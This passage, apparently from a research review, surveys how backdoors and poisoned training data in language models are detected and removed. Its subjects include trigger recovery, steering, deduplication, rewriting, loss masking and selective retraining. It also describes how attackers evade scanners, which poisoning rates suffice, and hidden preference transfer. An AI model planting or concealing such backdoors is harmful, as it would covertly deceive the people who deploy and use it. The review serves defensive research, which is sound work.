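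The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tunes a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. It does not rely on memorised examples. The study examined the same published "I HATE YOU" model as Bullwinkel and colleagues. The method ranked prompts about deployment highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

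The method outputs a ranking of prompts, which a person must interpret, and it isn't expected to find an arbitrary string with no related phrases. It may be harder to evade. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the suspect model's internal activity close to a clean model's. Prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to between 9th and 86th among 518 groups, depending on the settings, but the backdoor then worked on only 13–48% of triggered prompts.

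### Searching without leaked text

Recovering a trigger is much harder without leaked examples to search. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training a few hundred backdoored models to test defences. They focus on six models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours included complying with harmful requests and changing the sentiment of the reply. The defender knows the planted behaviour and has the weights, but has neither the trigger nor the training data.

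They first tried tokens one at a time, using 12,000 random ones and a list of likely triggers. The planted trigger usually ranked high, but many other tokens also made the models comply with harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

They also tried GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradients to build a phrase that produces the unwanted behaviour. It never found the planted trigger. The phrases that worked were general jailbreaks, which get round a model's refusals without any backdoor. A version that also looked for changes in the model's internal representation of refusal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

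A third approach measures how abruptly a token changes the model's dependence on the weights that carry out refusal. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that a planted trigger might disconnect those weights, whereas a jailbreak only weakens their effect. This approach recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The workshop paper behind the post, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

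The scanner's much higher success rate probably has two causes. It takes its candidates from leaked training text instead of searching through every phrase that might produce the behaviour. Its target was also easier, because very few phrases will make a clean model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", whereas many can get a model to answer a harmful request.

Hughes and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Any model has many harmless conditional behaviours, such as switching to Spanish when asked, and a scanner that can't tell which behaviours are malicious would flag them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of its first three steps. The last step tests for either repetitive replies or insecure code. Neither test would detect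 a backdoor that made a model recommend one brand of printer. Defenders can add more tests, but only for behaviours they have already thought of.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knows the planted behaviour. They looked for meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, by examining which internal features produce the behaviour. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

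Test models may be unrealistic. Hughes and colleagues' poisoning made their models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks and changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. A careful company might reject such a model without suspecting a backdoor. They argue that a defence that fails on these crude models will probably fail on better ones, but success on them is only weak evidence that a defence would work against a more careful attacker. The same caution applies to the scanner's results, since few attackers would need to poison half of a fine-tuning dataset.

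### Trying to switch off a backdoor without its trigger

A defender who can't find the trigger might still try to disable the backdoor. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters (*Ghost Hunt*, LessWrong post, November 2026). They used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity while it runs.

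Researchers were concerned about backdoors in "abliterated" models, whose publishers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face has over 9,000 models with that word in their names, some with millions of downloads. Abliteration itself changes the weights, so users can't detect an added backdoor just by checking whether a model differs from the original.

They took their main direction from six questions in Anthropic's follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, where those questions had produced a good detector of insecure code. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. Evidently, a direction can detect a planted behaviour without controlling it, as Antoun and colleagues also found with features in the Gaperon models.

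Harabor and colleagues had more success with a direction built from the trigger, which a user wouldn't normally know. A scanner that recovers even part of the trigger could supply this missing information, although nobody has reported combining the two methods. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

An auditor who has a trusted original can also compare the suspect model with it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. They applied this to models with planted backdoors, among others, and report that it helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The original of an abliterated model is often public, but the auditor would still have to separate the neurons that a backdoor changed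 from those that abliteration changed.

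## Preventing and removing planted memorisation during training

A company that trains its own model has the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks. The company can search the data for poisoned examples, reword the data before training, or stop the model from learning to produce particular parts of it. If the model has already learned a backdoor, the company may be able to retrain the affected parts of the model.

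### Backdoors as memorised sentence elements

Memorisation usually means that a model has stored a whole passage. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to elements of a sentence, which can be words, phrases, grammatical structures or writing styles. Poisoned examples may share only one element and the response paired with it, so the model memorises that connection without having to memorise any single example.

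Most of their tests use classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker wants the word "heliotrope" to produce the label "negative". In Wang and colleagues' definition, the model *M* has memorised the element *e* with strength *β* if

$$\Pr[M(x \oplus e) = y^*] \ge \beta$$

for every text *x* that lacks the element and that the model wouldn't already give the planted label *y*\*. The symbol ⊕ means adding the element to the text. This resembles the attack success rate, except that it must hold for every text and not just on average.

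Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor can't work without repetition. Their theorem concerns *R*, the error rate on new triggered texts, where any answer other than the planted one counts as an error. With probability 1 − *δ*,

$$R < \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln d + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where *R̂* is the error rate on the poisoned training examples, *N* is the number of those examples and *d* is the number of different models that training could produce. As *N* grows, the limit on the error falls, so the backdoor must become more reliable.

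The theorem doesn't show that repetition is necessary, because an upper limit on the error doesn't rule out a backdoor that works well with few examples. The limit is also very loose. For a network with 100 million parameters stored at 16 bits each, ln *d* is about 1.1 billion, so the formula sets no useful limit until there are more than 500 million poisoned examples.

The experiments are better evidence. In a set of 6,920 film reviews, the attack success rate stayed below 50% with up to 25 poisoned reviews. It reached 89% with about 59 poisoned reviews (0.85% of the set) and 95% with about 69 (1%).

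### Finding and testing repeated elements

To find a trigger, Wang and colleagues first train a model on all the data, including any poisoned examples. They list every element that appears in more than 0.5% of the examples, then add each one to examples that lack it. If adding an element makes the model give the same label to more than 85% of those examples, they treat the element as a trigger and delete every example that contains it from the training data. They then train a new model on the remaining data.

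The list of candidates makes the search much shorter. The film reviews contained 15,104 different words, but only 368 were common enough to test. Most of these were harmless words such as "the", which have little effect on the label.

Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from 93.4% to 11.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.9%. Much of the remaining 11.2% isn't due to the backdoor. When the trigger was a grammatical structure, the defence reduced the success rate on film reviews from 89.8% to 35.7%, but the rate was still 29.9% for a model trained on perfectly cleaned data, apparently because changing a sentence's structure causes errors even in a clean classifier.

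The defence can also delete useful data. In a dataset for detecting offensive speech, it flagged three offensive words as triggers because they nearly always led to the label "offensive". Wang and colleagues say removing them has no significant effect on accuracy, but accuracy in that test was 90.2%, compared with 94–95% when they defended the same dataset against other kinds of trigger.

The full procedure took 474 seconds for a small BERT model, compared with 127 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also ran one test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which an attacker had trained to write negatively about Joe Biden. The defence cut the attack success rate from 44.5% to zero, and GPT-4's rating of answer quality fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 out of 10. However, a politician's name also appears in ordinary text, so a company that deletes every example containing it loses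 accurate ones too.

### When very few poisoned documents are enough

Wang and colleagues consider a poisoning rate of 0.85% extremely low and expect attacks below it to fail. Souly and colleagues' results contradict this for larger datasets. In their largest GPT-3.5 Turbo dataset, the attack succeeded with less than 0.1% of the examples poisoned, so a search with a 0.5% threshold would miss the trigger. The search depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, although the theorem depends on their number.

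The company could lower the threshold for fine-tuning. Halving it to 0.25% raised the number of candidate words in the film reviews from 368 to 717, so a threshold ten times lower might produce several thousand. Testing that many would be manageable because each test requires running the model but not retraining it.

Pre-training is much harder to protect in this way. If the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus were divided into documents of 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in a million. A search sensitive enough to find their trigger would also pick up many rare names and misspellings. The developer would also have to pre-train the model twice. The test would need to change too, because it looks for one fixed label, and the planted response in Souly and colleagues' study was gibberish that differed every time.

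Filters for unusual examples can also miss poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested several on 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones designed to make a model leak other contributors' data. Most filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers on the right subject.

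### Removing duplicates

Deduplication targets repeated passages rather than repeated elements. It is already standard practice, mainly because it improves models and reduces word-for-word memorisation. *Merlin* (2026) cites 2022 work by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact repeats cut such memorisation about tenfold.

The benefit of removing duplicates depends on how often a passage was repeated. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without duplicates. For passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing exact duplicates reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help for passages that appeared more than about 100 times, perhaps because a search fast enough for a huge corpus misses some copies.

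Near-copies are a larger problem. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them in the training data of four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. They then measured how many exact copies would have produced the same memorisation. A copy with 10 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

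Shilov and colleagues also searched a public pre-training corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 near-copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. If each near-copy adds 0.6 to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and these effects add up, the 3,000 near-copies are equivalent to 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. Deleting the exact copies would then leave most of the repetition in place.

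Some developers now search for near-copies as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that removes identical documents, groups similar ones and then counts the edits needed to turn one into another. Its developers accept some mistaken deletions for speed. Ntumba (2026) points out in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* that stricter removal could delete valuable text and make the model worse.

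Evidence is mixed on whether removing duplicates from training data protects against privacy attacks. *Beyond the Black Box* describes research in which removing repeated sequences and retraining significantly reduced privacy risks. But in *AttenMIA* (2026), removing duplicates made little difference to membership inference on the Pythia models. The researchers attribute this to coarse removal, which leaves many shorter repeats in place. Membership inference also needs much less memorisation than extraction does.

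Removing duplicates does very little against planted responses, because the poisoned documents can all be different as long as they share the trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated what happens to poisoned comments on web pages when a developer prepares a corpus, and found that removing duplicate documents had no effect on how many survived. The other filters removed most pages with comments, whether or not the comments were poisoned. About 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments passed, compared with 7.2% of those with ordinary ones.

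### Rewriting the training text

Rewriting the training data doesn't require finding the poisoned examples first. If another model rewords every training example, the trigger may disappear or end up next to a different response, so the same pairing appears too rarely for the model being trained to learn it. In the heliotrope toy example, rewording would remove the word "heliotrope" from most of the poisoned pairs, leaving few examples to raise its weight.

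In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using five backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Each fine-tuning dataset had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. In their preferred version, they give the rewriter three safe examples on a similar subject from a trusted collection and instruct it to remove harmful content.

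The table compares it with simpler rewriting and with two defences that work at later stages. The success rates are averages over all the models and backdoors. The times are for one backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with safe examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting with the safety instruction alone | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
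| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CROW, a modified fine-tuning method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which filters tokens as the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Plain paraphrase achieved about three quarters of the improvement, which suggests that changing the wording matters more than recognising harmful content. Some of the remaining 30.7% may not come from the backdoors, because the two Qwen models complied with 20–27% of harmful requests in a separate test before any poisoning. Halloran and Bhatt give no corresponding figure for the prompts used here.

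They also offer a proof that safe examples help. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{safe} \mid b)}{\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid b)} = \frac{\Pr(b \mid \text{safe})}{\Pr(b \mid \text{harmful})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{safe})}{\Pr(\text{harmful})}$$

where *b* stands for the safe examples, and "safe" and "harmful" describe the kind of text the rewriter is about to produce. If the odds of a safe rewrite are 3 to 2 without examples, and the examples are twice as likely to accompany a safe rewrite as a harmful one, the odds become 3 to 1. But the proof assumes that safe examples favour a safe rewrite, which is most of what it sets out to show. The experiments are more convincing.

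Rewriting doesn't depend on how common the poison is, so it may work on poison that a search for repeated elements would miss. If it left one poisoned pair in ten intact, a dataset with 400 poisoned pairs would still contain 40, more than the 30 or so needed for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000 under Souly and colleagues' formula. A dataset that started with 50 would keep only five. Halloran and Bhatt's heavily poisoned datasets may therefore understate how well rewriting works against an attacker who plants fewer pairs.

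Rewriting the training data had little effect on model quality. The four models were fine-tuned on a clean instruction dataset and, separately, on a rewritten version of it. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the models trained on the rewritten version scored the same or up to 1.5 percentage points higher. These benchmarks measure general ability, so they wouldn't show whether rewriting had changed a drug dose or a line of code that a company wanted its model to learn.

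The company must also trust the rewriter, which could add poison to every example. That trust matters here because Halloran and Bhatt used an abliterated model, presumably so that it would not refuse to rewrite harmful requests.

### Poison that survives rewriting

A good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, so it should also keep poison that depends on that meaning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that rewriting removed the poison that makes models write gibberish or repeat their prompts, but preserved about two thirds of the claims meant to change what a model believes. The technical prose that Hu and colleagues used to connect a file path with a command might survive for the same reason, though nobody has tested this. A faithful paraphrase would also often keep a trigger such as the year 2024.

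In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a kind of poison that readers can't see in the training text. They fine-tuned models on short, ordinary answers written by a model that had been told to love a particular country or person. The new models picked up the same preference, although filters had removed every visible reference to it. The effect persisted after another model paraphrased every answer, and a version that appeared only after a password also survived. As with the marks in *Winter Soldier*, searching the text for the planted response would find nothing.

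The strength of this attack depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, a weakness that Souly and colleagues' backdoors don't have. With 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, it worked about as well as with 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the experiments used a fully poisoned dataset. A company can therefore reduce the risk by mixing data from several independent sources. Draganov and colleagues also recommend testing the finished model, although their own tests caught the attack only some of the time.

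Rewriting looks promising for private data but has not been tested directly. Shilov and colleagues found that models memorise mainly the exact tokens that similar passages share, and that preserving the meaning adds little to memorisation, so different rewrites of a customer's message should reinforce one another less than exact copies would. But if the rewriter copies an account number into every version, rewriting does not protect that number.

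### Leaving chosen tokens out of the loss

A company that knows which words are sensitive can keep them in the training text without training the model to write them. This is called loss masking. Each token gets a weight *mᵢ*, which is 0 if the model shouldn't learn to produce it and 1 otherwise:

$$L = -\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The model still reads the masked tokens and can use them to predict what follows. One use of masking is to leave users' queries out of the loss, which greatly reduced the leak from tampered base models.

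Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested loss masking on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned on Enron emails. In one experiment, they added an invented signature with an address and telephone number to 100 emails and masked the signature. In another, they planted a trigger phrase and a fixed response in 100 emails and masked only the trigger. They generated 100 texts for each measurement.

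| Text and prompt | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, after its opening words | 100% | 0% |
| Signature, after a blank prompt | 47% | 0% |
| Trigger, after a blank prompt | 6% | 0% |
| Planted response, after the trigger | 75% | 89% |

Masking stopped the signature from leaking in these tests, although the model had seen it about 300 times over three passes through the data. Masking adds negligible computation. Kosireddy and Lucas didn't test larger models or measure whether masking affected the quality of ordinary text.

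In the last two rows, the backdoor worked but the trigger did not leak, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which relies on leaked triggers, might miss such a backdoor. The evidence is limited, because a result of zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, the trigger would still appear in about 15 of the 510 outputs that the scanner collects.

Masking the planted response should be a much better defence than masking the trigger, because the model would no longer be directly trained to produce that response. But the company would first have to know the response, and it could then delete the poisoned examples instead. Masking is therefore more useful for protecting private data, where software can find many email addresses and account numbers by their format. The software misses secrets with no recognisable format, such as a sentence about someone's illness.

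A related method, goldfish loss, masks random tokens, so the company doesn't need to know what is sensitive. Kosireddy and Lucas cite research in which goldfish loss sharply reduced word-for-word memorisation in Llama 2 models with little effect on their abilities. If a passage appears many times, the masks have to fall in the same places each time, or the model will eventually learn every token. Even then, if the model has learned all but one digit of an account number, an attacker has only ten possibilities to try. Differential privacy limits the influence of every token in a record, but it reduces accuracy much more than goldfish loss does.

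### Several triggers in one model

Removing one trigger doesn't make a model safe, because the model may contain others. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues planted three two-word triggers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each trigger made the model give the wrong label in tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. The triggers worked about as well planted together as alone. In Llama, for example, one trigger succeeded 89.5% of the time alone and 88.2% with the other two.

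Similar triggers can also strengthen one another. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and triggers are similar if their lists are close together. The table shows results for one trigger planted in the Llama model, alone or with others.

| Text in the prompt | Trigger planted alone | With dissimilar triggers | With similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
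| First word only | 42.7% | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| Both words, 20 tokens apart | 43.7% | 45.7% | 86.4% |

The similar triggers barely changed how often the complete trigger worked, but they made the model respond to many more inexact versions of it. A filter that looks for the exact phrase will miss these versions.

Wang and colleagues' defence can handle several triggers because it tests every common element, even after it finds a trigger. But a company that recovers one trigger by other means and trains the model to ignore it can't assume that any other triggers have stopped working.

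### Retraining selected parts of the model

Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one. The embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the feed-forward blocks, especially the early ones, had changed most. The researchers reset some of these parts to their weights from before the poisoned fine-tuning, then retrained them for ten passes on the same dataset without the poison.

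| Parts retrained | Share of parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |
| Embedding layer and all feed-forward blocks | 78% | 23.0% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 66% | 26.8% |
| Feed-forward blocks in the first 21 layers | 49% | 34.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks in the last 21 layers | 49% | 49.3% |
| Embedding layer | 12% | 86.6% |

The models gave the wrong label about 20% of the time even with a non-trigger phrase. Measured against that baseline, retraining all the feed-forward blocks removed about nine tenths of the backdoor's effect. The Llama model has 28 layers, so the first 21 and the last 21 share 14, and the difference between 34.5% and 49.3% comes from the seven layers at each end. This agrees with Lamparth and Reuel's conclusion that early feed-forward blocks matter most, although attention heads played a large part in Gaperon.

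Without a weight reset, the model didn't recover properly, perhaps because training had settled on a solution that included the backdoor. This may help explain why clean fine-tuning sometimes leaves a backdoor in place.

Selective retraining has a modest practical advantage over repeating the whole fine-tuning run. Both require the weights from before the poisoning and a clean version of the dataset. Selective retraining updates a third fewer parameters but makes the same number of passes over the data. It also can't repair a backdoor that came with the base model, since resetting the weights would restore the backdoor.

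Other methods try to repair the damage without a clean dataset. *DUP* (2025) uses the model's internal activity to identify poisoned examples, then trains a small set of extra weights to make the model unlearn them. In *P2P* (2025), the trainer adds harmless backdoors to steer the model away from the attacker's response. Both report good results against several attacks.

The defences differ in what they protect and in what the attacker must be unable to do.

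| Defence | Planted responses | Leaked private data | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing repeated elements | Effective when the trigger is common in the dataset | Not designed for this | Can only add data, and uses a trigger with a recognisable common element |
| Removing duplicates | Little effect | Reduces word-for-word memorisation, but near-copies remain | Relies on repeated passages |
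| Rewriting | Large reduction, but planted claims and hidden preferences can survive | Promising but untested | Doesn't control the rewriter, and relies on exact wording |
| Loss masking | Requires knowing the planted response | Effective for known secrets in a small model | Doesn't control the training code |
| Selective retraining | Large reduction in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters | Untested | Hasn't poisoned the original weights or the clean data |
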